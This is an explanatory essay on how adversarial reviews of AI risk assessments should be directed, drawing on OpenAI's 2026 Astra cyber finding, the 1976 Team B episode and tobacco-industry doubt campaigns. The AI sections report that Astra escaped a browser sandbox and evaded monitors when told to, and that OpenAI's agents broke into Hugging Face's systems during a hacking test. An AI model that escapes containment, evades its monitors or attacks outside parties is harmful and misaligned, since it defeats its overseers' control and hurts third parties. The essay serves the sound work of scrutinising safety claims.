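# Should adversarial reviewers of AI risk argue for more danger, for less, or for both?

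## What does it mean for a review to push in one direction?

In an adversarial review, someone is assigned or chooses to attack an assessment and look for reasons it is wrong. Armies and intelligence services have used the method for decades. After Israeli analysts failed to foresee the Arab attack of October 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side") to dispute prevailing assumptions, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). After the same war, William Colby, then director of the CIA, proposed a formal devil's advocate for American intelligence, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, an article in the agency's journal. More recently, outside researchers have used adversarial review to challenge what the companies building the most capable AI systems conclude about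 the dangers of their own products.

Whoever sets up a challenge team, the group that does the attacking, may tell it which conclusion to argue for. People worry about this instruction because of two historical cases. In 1976 a panel of outside experts, Team B, challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet power and made the threat look larger than it was. For decades, cigarette manufacturers paid scientists to make the evidence that smoking causes cancer look unsettled. A review of AI risk could also exaggerate or understate the danger, so it matters whether reviewers are told to argue for more danger, for less, for both, or for whatever they come to believe.

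### How an AI developer reaches a finding

A capability finding is a claim that an AI model can, or cannot, do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers mostly follow the same process to reach one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, a company's own staff first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. If it does, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A reviewer can therefore challenge the developer's claim about what the model can do or its claim about whether the safeguards are good enough.

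OpenAI went through every step in public with its model Astra in the summer of 2026. Under OpenAI's two thresholds, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards while it is still in development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

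On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and continued testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 severe flaws made public more recently. Astra also did well on that test, using two previously unknown flaws. In tests directed by experts, it then broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

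On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It released the model two days later. Under OpenAI's rules, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Astra's finding was positive, and positive findings are easier to support, because a model that has broken out of a browser is clearly able to. A finding that a model *cannot* do something rests on failed attempts, and somebody with a better method might succeed. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, faced this problem in February 2026 when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold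 was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Developers can set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the safety objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases.

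A risk report has a looser form. It gathers the evidence for and against risks from a developer's systems and states how high the developer judges those risks to be. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

### Why outsiders want the findings challenged

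Nearly all of this happens inside the company that wants to sell the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see several problems with that. Members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. The company is also racing for market position while it decides whether its own product is too dangerous to release, and safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Much of the evidence is confidential, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes as evidence that outside scrutiny helps, because the tests found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo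 Research, so they have some stake in the demand for more assessment, though the point about confidential evidence does not depend on their authority.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed hacking incidents involving their models. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), writing in *Fortune*, pointed out that the public knew of these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Risk reports only partly close this gap between what companies know and what the public knows. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed Anthropic's reports as a gain in transparency but observed that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

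The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires independent outside assessors under certain conditions, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). But there is little agreement on what the assessors should examine or how a developer should act on their findings.

### How adversarial review differs from peer review and red teaming

An ordinary peer reviewer judges whether a piece of work is sound and may be severe, but doesn't take a side. An adversarial reviewer starts by assuming the work is wrong and looks for where it fails. The two may raise the same objections, but they differ in how hard they search and what they search for. Readers of an adversarial review have to allow for the fact that the reviewer set out to produce a long list of objections.

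The confusion with red teaming is harder to avoid because the term has changed meaning. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to Prussian army war games, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red for the enemy, and later to American Cold War simulations, in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the older, broader sense, a red team challenges the assumptions behind a plan, ideally before anyone carries it out. In AI, red teaming has come to mean, more narrowly, that people or other AI models interact with a finished model to make it produce harmful or incorrect output.

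Adversarial reviewers challenge a claim about a model, while AI red teamers attack the model itself. OpenAI's testers are red teaming when they try to trick Astra into helping with a cyberattack. In one set of these tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the company's previous model. Someone who asks whether 91.5% is high enough to conclude that Astra is fit for release is doing adversarial review. Access to the model would help with that but isn't necessary.

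The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes adversarial testing from holistic review, in which assessors trace the reasoning from test results to a safety conclusion. It lists flaws that these assessors find, such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, and using supportive data while dismissing contrary results. Holistic review is adversarial only when someone sets out to defeat the argument.

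### Missed danger and false alarm

A capability finding, or the decision that follows from it, can be wrong in two ways. It can treat a dangerous system as safe, which is a missed danger, or a safe system as dangerous, which is a false alarm.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is an example of a missed danger. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems while working through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and had not extended it to every run in which models used tools. OpenAI later judged from tests that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the mistake was to treat an internal test as safe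 enough to run with less protection than the products had. The incident harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

As an example of a false alarm, suppose that Astra had in fact fallen short of the Critical threshold. Nothing suggests that it did, but a wrong finding would have had the same consequences. OpenAI says it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. It also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, and this kind of monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Customers would have been affected too, because OpenAI at first restricted the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and warned that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work. That includes defensive work, since people who look for flaws to repair them need the same abilities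 as people who look for flaws to exploit them.

A false alarm affects the developer first and its customers soon after, while a missed danger can harm people with no connection to the developer. False alarms are also harder to discover. A missed danger may come to light when it does harm, but a false alarm can go unnoticed forever, because nobody sees the work that a withheld model would have done.

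### What gives a review its direction

Three choices settle which way a review pushes, and the people who set it up may make some of them without noticing.

A review can push in one direction most obviously through the conclusion its challenge team attacks. Attacking a finding of safety can raise the estimate of danger or leave it unchanged, while attacking a finding of danger can lower it or leave it unchanged. Developers make separate claims about how dangerous a model's abilities are and whether it is safe enough to release, so it matters which claim the team attacks. OpenAI judged Astra to be highly dangerous in its abilities and safe enough to release. A team arguing for more danger would have little reason to dispute the first judgement and strong reason to dispute the second.

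The choice of reviewers can also make a review lean. Six reviewers who have argued for years that AI companies understate their risks will probably lean toward finding danger, even if their instructions are neutral. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers who know the subject, who have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on working with such companies. These conditions protect against reviewers who would go easy on Anthropic, but the policy has no comparable condition for reviewers whose reputation depends on finding danger.

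Reviewers also struggle to stay independent of the developer. METR, a research organisation that reviews developers' risk assessments, takes no payment for this work, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models and free use of them. An outsider who refused all such help could examine much less. Dependence on the developer may also favour quick numerical tests over slower investigations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises this concern, as does older work on conflicts of interest in financial auditing.

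The least visible choice is the burden of proof, which determines who must convince the decision-maker and who wins if nobody does. In a safety case the developer carries it because, as Buhl and colleagues explain, the system is assumed to be unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. OpenAI followed a similar rule on August 7, when it brought in stricter controls because it could not rule out the Critical level.

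### Four designs

These choices allow many combinations, but four designs cover most of what people have tried or proposed.

In the first, the challenge team argues for more danger. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review. Google DeepMind's safety case argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They checked each step of the safety case for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step, and then built counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

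A team can instead argue for less danger. In response to the Astra finding, it might point out that the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, while the expert tests OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system. It might add that the published results came from a special form of access, not the version ordinary customers use. OpenAI could reply that the threshold concerns what the model can do, whoever has access to it. The team's job would be to make such arguments anyway and see which hold up.

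Reviewers may also be free to agree with the developer. They look for errors as hard as they like, but nobody has told them which conclusion to reach. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on these terms, and published both its original review and an updated one, with an explanation of the differences. Anthropic's policy also fits this design. Anthropic asks reviewers to judge whether a report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, and to give reasons for any disagreement with its key claims, but doesn't require them to disagree.

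Finally, a decision-maker can have both sides argued, much as a court hears opposing lawyers. Two teams receive the same evidence. In Astra's case, one would attack the Critical finding with the points above. The other would attack the safeguards, noting that 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own test got past the model's refusals and that OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to try. Each team would then answer the other in front of someone from neither team who knows enough to judge the answers on substance rather than fluency.

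## How did Team B make the Soviet threat look larger?

During the Cold War, the American intelligence agencies set out their joint view of Soviet nuclear forces in a National Intelligence Estimate, a secret report for the president and senior officials, which they revised almost every year. Analysts from the CIA, the armed services and the State Department drafted it together, and an agency that disagreed could add a dissent. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the former State Department official Raymond Garthoff, compares their forecasts with the forces that the Soviet Union went on to build. In December 1957 the estimators thought it might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. Satellite photographs exposed that mistake, and the estimators then forecast too few missiles. In 1964 they expected between 400 and 700 by mid-1970, but the Soviet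 Union had 1,371.

The low forecasts troubled the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of eminent outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller. The historian Pulcini reports in *Breaking the ONE* that in April 1974 the board concluded that Soviet leaders believed they were close to overall superiority. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency replied that the board had not gone far enough. Politics also played a part, as several board members took a hard line on the Soviet Union. Garthoff notes that some of them were then helping to organise what became the Committee on the Present Danger. They wanted the United States to repudiate détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, and the arms-control talks that went with it.

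According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman wrote to President Ford in August 1975 to propose a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would check whether the agencies' own data supported different conclusions. William Colby, who had himself proposed a devil's advocate after the 1973 war, resisted this proposal. With the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs, he suggested that the board first examine the estimate already in preparation. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976. By then George Bush, the future president, had replaced Colby. Ford was also facing a challenge from Republican hard-liners, and Pulcini thinks this is why Ford gave in. Bush consented, and by June he and the board had agreed on the ground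 rules.

### Three teams with different results

There were three B Teams. One examined Soviet air defences, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet strategic objectives, meaning what the Soviet leaders wanted their weapons for. The objectives team became famous, and most people who speak of Team B mean only that group of hawkish critics. The "A Team" was the analysts already working on the 1976 estimate, which covered far more ground than the questions given to the B Teams. The two sides worked separately and met formally three times after the B Teams had finished their first drafts.

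The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the two technical teams had made a constructive contribution and that there had been real give-and-take between them and the agencies. It judged the objectives team much more harshly, finding that the team's membership had made the outcome "predetermined". Part of the difference is probably due to the questions the teams studied. Analysts who disagree about a missile's accuracy can check data from its test flights, but there was much less evidence to check about Soviet intentions. In January 1977, the official who sent out a new estimate on the subject conceded in a cover note, since published by the U.S. State Department, that "very little hard evidence" was available on Soviet objectives for strategic forces. When evidence is that thin, conclusions depend more on people's prior opinions, so the choice of team members matters more.

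The committee also faulted the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate eminent and articulate critics. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the objectives team, which also had two retired generals and an advisory panel that included Paul Nitze, a veteran official and prominent critic of the arms talks. Anyone watching these debates would have had trouble separating the strength of an argument from the standing of the person who made it.

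Nobody supervised the objectives team closely either. The board and Bush had agreed that the team would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort attacking far older ones. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) includes an annex that goes back to 1962. The team argued that only a long record could reveal persistent errors of method, which is partly reasonable. But showing that analysts undercounted missiles in 1964 can't settle whether their successors were undercounting in 1976, which was what the president needed to know.

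Details then leaked to the press, most prominently in the *New York Times* on December 26, 1976, although Bush and the board's new chairman had both forbidden any disclosure. The Senate committee called the published details garbled and one-sided. It never established who leaked them, but it found that one published claim, that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", was wrong.

Even so, the committee recommended that outside experts continue to criticise the estimates, provided that they represent a broad range of views and that whoever commissions them watches their work more closely. It thought the advisory board had been right to seek an outside challenge, and it criticised the official estimators for discussing Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful.

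### Worst-case drift, step by step

Worst-case drift happens when an estimate moves from what is likely toward the worst that nobody can rule out. Readers can trace this drift in Team B's report, which the CIA has since declassified. The drift began before the team had looked at any evidence.

Team B described its task as determining whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and therefore more threatening, than the estimators believed. A good case can be made for a conclusion that is probably false, and nobody asked the team whether one could also be made for the opposite. The board and Bush then chose people to suit the question. Team B's report described its members as experts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". Pipes and his colleagues added that they had tried to be objective, and there is no reason to doubt that they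 tried. But a team chosen from one segment of opinion has nobody to question the assumptions its members share.

The assumption mattered most when the team inferred what Soviet leaders intended from what their forces could do. American intelligence had identified more than 700 Soviet military facilities built to withstand nuclear attack. Team B called this programme "clear evidence of the Soviet desire to achieve a nuclear war fighting capability". But a government that only wanted to deter an attack would also protect its headquarters, because it could not threaten to retaliate if a first strike would destroy its ability to give orders. The bunkers appeared to confirm Team B's explanation, but they fitted both explanations about equally well and so did little to show which was right. Team B's argument depended mainly on other evidence, chiefly Soviet military writings that treated nuclear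 war as something a country could fight and win.

Team B's treatment of anti-submarine warfare is stranger. American submarines armed with nuclear missiles were hard to find at sea, and the Soviet Union was spending heavily on ways to detect them without sound, such as by magnetic effects or disturbances in the water. American intelligence had seen no working system of this kind in service, possibly because the research had not succeeded. But Team B wrote that, given the money spent, the absence of a system was "difficult to understand", and that the implication "could be" that the Soviets had already deployed some.

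This reasoning gets the effect of missing evidence backwards. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the Soviet navy has such a system, and that American intelligence would spot it 60% of the time if it existed. When nobody spots one, the probability that it exists falls to about 15%. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, the probability would stay at 30%. It could rise only if analysts were more likely to report a system when none existed than when one did. Heavy spending was a fair reason to start with a higher probability, but the failure to find a system was not a reason to raise it further.

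Finally, the team argued from what was possible instead of what was likely. The estimators had written in 1975 that the Soviets had "little potential" for success in finding and tracking submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B answered that nobody could forecast the odds until experts had reviewed the evidence thoroughly, but that "we are certain that these probabilities are not zero". The estimators had called the probability low, not zero, so Team B could refute the claim it attributed to them without showing that the danger was at all likely. The complaint had some merit, since a flat ten-year forecast about secret research does look overconfident. But a fair correction would have been a wider range of outcomes, including the possibility that the whole programme would fail.

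The steps also built on one another, as they did with the Backfire bomber. The CIA thought the Soviets had built this aircraft mainly to attack targets in Europe and Asia. Team B listed the evidence for that view: the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, rarely practised refuelling in flight, flew fairly short missions and had not used the Arctic bases they would need. But it noted that every Backfire seen so far had refuelling equipment, so the aircraft could reach the United States if the Soviets chose. Although only about 20 were in service, Team B expected production to reach "perhaps 500" by early 1984. It then treated this guess as evidence of intent, reasoning that the Soviets would have more bombers than they needed for Europe and Asia alone, which suggested that they meant some of them for America.

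Team B left most of its hedges out of the summary, where it wrote that Soviet programmes "leave little reasonable doubt" that the country's leaders were determined to achieve the greatest possible superiority. Busy officials tend to read the summary, as Team B pointed out when it complained about where the official estimators had put their discussion of civil defence.

Estimates can drift toward the worst case without a team of hawks. In the 1950s, the official estimators assumed that underestimating Soviet power could bring disaster, while overestimating it would bring only what Garthoff calls "over insurance". That assumption led them to estimate 500 missiles when the actual number was four. A decision-maker may well want to prepare for an unlikely catastrophe, and can set the burden of proof accordingly. But if an estimator has already raised the probability to be on the safe side, and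 the decision-maker then also errs on the safe side, they count the same caution twice.

### What the senators disagreed about

Three members of the committee added separate views to its 1978 report, and their disagreement is more useful than the findings they all accepted.

Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to force a bleaker estimate. After reading the correspondence, he thought board members wanted to change the estimate's conclusions more than improve its quality. He also denied that the agencies needed a new way to express dissent. The armed services already helped draft the estimate and often dissented from it, and in 1976 the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than the CIA or the State Department had. Hart saw value in worst-case analysis, but he wanted the director of the CIA to give the president a catalogue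 of what an adversary might do and, separately, a best judgement of what was likely to happen.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, saw nothing improper in the one-sided membership. The purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had played down the Soviet build-up, so he thought it made sense to appoint people who disagreed with the estimators. He wrote that if anyone had set up a Team B in 1962, it would have made sense to fill it with people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead behind the forecast of 500 missiles. On this view, challengers should argue against whichever way the estimators have been leaning, so the teams would be hawkish in some years and dovish in others.

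Moynihan's argument is strong if the estimators are still making the old mistake and the challengers only explain it. But Team B's mandate also included judging whether the threat was larger at the time. Being right about why forecasts failed in the 1960s does not give someone special authority about Soviet bombers in 1984.

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected to the whole method of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's inquiry. The committee had declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, and he thought it logically impossible to assess the quality of opposing arguments without doing so. He also resented the word "predetermined", which he took to accuse distinguished scholars of dishonesty. The word need not mean that, since an honest panel can still be predictable, but he was right that a predictable conclusion may be true. He argued that the estimates had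 been out of touch with reality for ten years in a row. He conceded that the agencies were not dovish, but said that hawkish dissents had ended up in footnotes while the main text stayed dovish.

Wallop's position has a practical weakness, because nobody in 1978 could have said how many bombers the Soviet Union would have in 1984. A committee that waited to find out could not have advised anyone. At the time, the committee could only ask whether the procedure tended to produce good answers. Moynihan proposed a test that everyone could apply later, based on how well each line of argument predicted and explained events.

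### Who was right?

Garthoff applied something close to that test after the Cold War, once the records were available. He is not neutral, since he handled Soviet affairs at the State Department when the disputed estimates appeared, and he plainly dislikes Team B's politics. But most of his evidence consists of numbers, and weapons that either appeared or didn't. The table compares Team B's forecasts and judgements with those of the official analysts and with the outcomes he reports.

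| Subject | Team B, 1976 | Official analysts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, with the range to strike the United States | CIA: mainly for targets in Europe and Asia | 235 by 1984, trained and deployed for Europe and Asia |
| Detecting submarines without sound | Some systems perhaps already in service, with more to come | Little chance of success within ten years | The threat did not arise |
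| Mobile missiles | SS-16 programme would "continue apace"; SS-20s could gain intercontinental range | SS-16 programme would stay small | No SS-16s deployed and no SS-20s converted |
| Military spending | The civilian economy would not hold back strategic forces | Growth of 4–5% a year from 1976 | Growth of about 2% a year, with weapons purchases almost flat |
| Strategic balance | Soviet leaders might well expect superiority within ten years | Soviet leaders hoped for more freedom of action abroad | In 1980 the United States had 9,200 long-range warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000 |

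All of Team B's errors in the table make the Soviet Union look more dangerous. If the panel had only been careless, its errors would have been split more evenly between overstating and understating the threat. The official analysts estimated Soviet weapons more accurately than Team B did. They did badly on Soviet military spending, which Team B also got wrong, and the CIA did not correct its own figure until 1982.

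The last row needs more care because the Soviet Union's failure to achieve superiority doesn't prove that its leaders did not want it, and Team B had expressly declined to assess their chances. Garthoff relies partly on events ten years later, when Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament. But Gorbachev was a new leader with new ideas, and his policies are weak evidence of what Leonid Brezhnev hoped for in 1976. Better evidence comes from 1981, when Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert against a surprise nuclear attack by the West. Leaders who thought they were ahead would have had less reason to do that. Garthoff concedes that records may never fully settle what the Soviet leadership believed, but he has seen no sign that it ever thought it could survive and win a nuclear war.

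He also writes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, which is too sweeping. For the CIA's draft review *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (February 1977), intelligence staff reread the estimates since 1960 to see which complaints held up. They found that Team B had "asserted, not documented" its alternative view of Soviet aims. But they agreed with its main complaint about method, that the estimators had engaged in mirror-imaging by assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as American ones did. Because Americans regarded a secure ability to retaliate as enough, analysts had expected the Soviets to stop building once they had it. Soviet military writings available at the time suggested otherwise, but few analysts had the time to study them properly. The staff rejected Team B's suggestion that the estimators had bent their findings to suit arms-control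 policy, and attributed the low forecasts of the 1960s to reasonable inferences from the evidence available then.

Team B was largely right about why past estimates had gone wrong but largely wrong about what would happen next. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence praised the way the technical teams had worked, but it did not check their answers. Garthoff later found that Team B had overestimated the accuracy of two important Soviet missiles. He doesn't say which of the three reports he means, but the objectives team referred its readers to the accuracy team on that subject. The official estimators made the same mistake between 1977 and 1980, after Soviet tests went better than expected, and for some years they feared that a surprise attack could destroy America's land-based missiles.

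Garthoff's figures also undermine Moynihan's defence, though nobody could have known this in 1978. The board had attacked the estimates of 1974 and 1975 as complacent. In every year from 1974 to 1986, the estimators overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. They expected 10 of 17 new or improved weapons too early and only one too late. The board was right that earlier estimates had been too low, but it set up a team to push them higher at about the time they were already becoming too high without its help.

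Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, published in its journal in 2025, introduces excerpts from the report by claiming that official assessments had become "divorced from reality" and that Team B changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The institute believes that mirror-imaging and the other errors Team B identified still distort American views of adversaries. The CIA's internal review supports it on mirror-imaging. The claim about influence is harder to sustain, because Garthoff found that the few changes that seemed to follow Team B's advice came from new evidence rather than its arguments, though the exercise did encourage hawks in the military intelligence services and make some CIA wording more cautious. Team B may have had more effect outside the agencies. Moynihan observed in early 1978 that the idea of a Soviet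 drive for superiority had gone in about a year "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy".

The institute does not mention the 500 bombers or any other failed forecast. Its excerpts include Team B's assurance that it had tried to be objective, but omit, with an ellipsis, the original report's explanation that the members were chosen for their sombre views.

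## How have experts been used to make real dangers look doubtful?

While Team B's errors made a threat look larger, American cigarette manufacturers paid experts for about half a century to make a danger look doubtful. Their campaign is the best-documented case of manufactured doubt, meaning uncertainty that an interested party creates or exaggerates to delay action on a danger. Many of the scientists they paid were competent and sincere, and some of their criticisms were correct, so an outsider who hears one objection can't easily tell whether it comes from an honest critic or from a campaign.

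In 2025 the US Department of Energy asked five researchers to review the science of climate change, and other scientists accused them of copying the tobacco industry's tactics. That accusation is unusually easy to test because a court forced the department to release the group's emails.

### The industry's research committee

By 1953 several studies had found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other people to be heavy smokers, and researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar. That December the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. A few weeks later they published a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that the authorities disagreed about the cause, and they promised to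 pay for independent research.

Tobacco companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, in January 1954. Over four decades it gave university scientists hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for respectable work. In a survey of its grantees that Michael Cummings and colleagues published in 1991, the great majority said that smoking was an addiction that caused serious and often fatal disease. The companies only needed to be able to tell the public that research was still going on, so they didn't need these scientists to deny the danger.

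A 1969 internal memo at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson described the strategy. "Doubt is our product," it reads, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind.

### How a finding becomes a controversy

The tobacco companies began by demanding more proof than the decision needed. Strong evidence is enough for a smoker to decide to quit or for a government to decide to print a warning on the packet. The industry treated the question as open until somebody could show exactly how smoke caused cancer, which nobody could do in 1954. This suited the companies, which could go on selling cigarettes until somebody else proved the case for restricting them.

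Tobacco companies also paid for research on other possible causes of smokers' lung cancer, including heredity and viruses. When the argument moved to second-hand smoke, the industry took an interest in ventilation and other indoor pollutants. Good research could still mislead, because a disease can have many causes and finding another one doesn't rule out tobacco.

Meanwhile its consultants attacked the evidence one study at a time. This works well against small risks, because almost any single study of a small risk is inconclusive. *Passive smoking* (Peto and Doll, 1986) discussed one such study, by the statistician and industry consultant Peter Lee and his colleagues. It had data on only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. Those married to smokers had an estimated risk 1.1 times that of the others, but the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5 to 2.4. If living with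 a smoker really raises the risk by 25%, a study of this size would fail to detect the increase about nine times in ten. Thirteen such studies that averaged a 25% increase would together just rule out chance by the usual standard, although a critic could truthfully call each one inconclusive.

The next step was to publicise the disagreement. On June 20, 1986, *The Times* of London covered Lee's study under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" and reported that it involved over 12,000 people. Within three days, according to Peto and Doll, the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council was using the article. American coverage followed a similar pattern. Kennedy and Bero (1999) examined 272 newspaper and magazine articles on passive smoking published between 1981 and 1994, while the evidence of harm was accumulating, and found that 62% described the research as controversial.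 Newspapers quoted industry representatives in 52% of their articles, but only 15 of the 121 studies cited came from industry projects or publications, so the controversy reached readers mainly through spokesmen rather than studies.

Finally, the tobacco industry presented the result as balance. A reporter who quotes a health official and a tobacco spokesman treats both people fairly, but a reader may conclude that the evidence is evenly divided.

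The tobacco industry sometimes designed studies to get the answer it wanted. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, found that the cigarette company RJ Reynolds had thought of the "16 Cities Study" of people's exposure to smoke and kept substantial control over it. The company wanted to stop the federal workplace safety agency from limiting smoke at work. The study combined data from workplaces that did and didn't restrict smoking, which made exposure at work look low beside exposure at home. The average may have been accurate, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict smoking needs to know the exposure in workplaces without restrictions. Barnes and colleagues calculated from the same data that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and almost eliminate it for most others. They were longstanding critics of the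 industry and were answering the study's lead author in print, but their objection to the comparison is sound regardless.

### What Barnes and Bero found

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that compared experts' conclusions about passive smoking with their links to the tobacco industry. They collected 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on the health effects of passive smoking, and 39 of them (37%) concluded that it was not harmful. Of the 31 reviews by authors with industry links, 29 found no harm. Of the other 75, only 10 did.

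Of the factors tested, including a review's quality, peer-review status, exact topic and date, only industry affiliation predicted its conclusion. After controlling for the other factors, the odds of a conclusion favoring the industry were 88.4 times as high for affiliated reviews as for unaffiliated ones (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is wide because only two affiliated reviews went against the industry.

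The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, which is a common misreading of an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the rest. That means 94% of affiliated reviews found no harm, compared with 13% of the others, so affiliated reviews were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

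These figures can't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. The industry may have sought out people who already doubted the danger, much as the board behind Team B chose men known for their sombre views. Either way, readers saw a literature in which more than a third of reviews found no harm and three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding. Readers couldn't have detected the slant by looking for poor-quality reviews, because quality did not predict the conclusion once affiliation was taken into account.

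### When the industry had a point

In a report dated December 1992, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a known cause of cancer in humans and estimated that it caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers. Tobacco interests sued, and in July 1998 William Osteen, a federal judge in North Carolina, threw out the report's main scientific chapters. He found that the agency had "publicly committed to a conclusion before research had begun", had failed to consult the industry as the law required, and had changed its methods to reach the result it wanted.

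His complaint about methods concerned the confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The agency pooled 11 American studies and estimated that marriage to a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 19%, a relative risk of 1.19. If the range includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. Scientists usually report a 95% interval, as the agency had in an earlier draft, but its final report used a 90% interval, which is narrower and so less likely to include 1.

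The agency used a 90% interval because tobacco smoke was already known to cause cancer in smokers, so nobody seriously thought that breathing it second-hand protected people. If the only question is whether a risk goes up, a 90% interval corresponds to the ordinary 5% standard for ruling out chance. That argument would have been more persuasive if the agency had made it before it saw the data. Critics also complained that the agency had left out a large American study published in 1992, whose inclusion might have weakened the result.

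The published 90% interval ran from 1.04 to 1.35. Those figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 1.02 to 1.39, which barely excludes 1, so the agency's switch to a 90% interval did not alone produce the finding. Osteen nevertheless accepted the industry's claim that the wider interval would have included 1. The industry was right to object that the agency had changed its standard late in the process and in a convenient direction, and it had a fair case on the missing study.

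An appeals court overturned Osteen's decision in December 2002 because the agency's report had no regulatory force, so courts could not review it. The judges did not rule on the statistics, so the reversal did not vindicate the agency's methods. Osteen's ruling had not refuted the agency's conclusion either.

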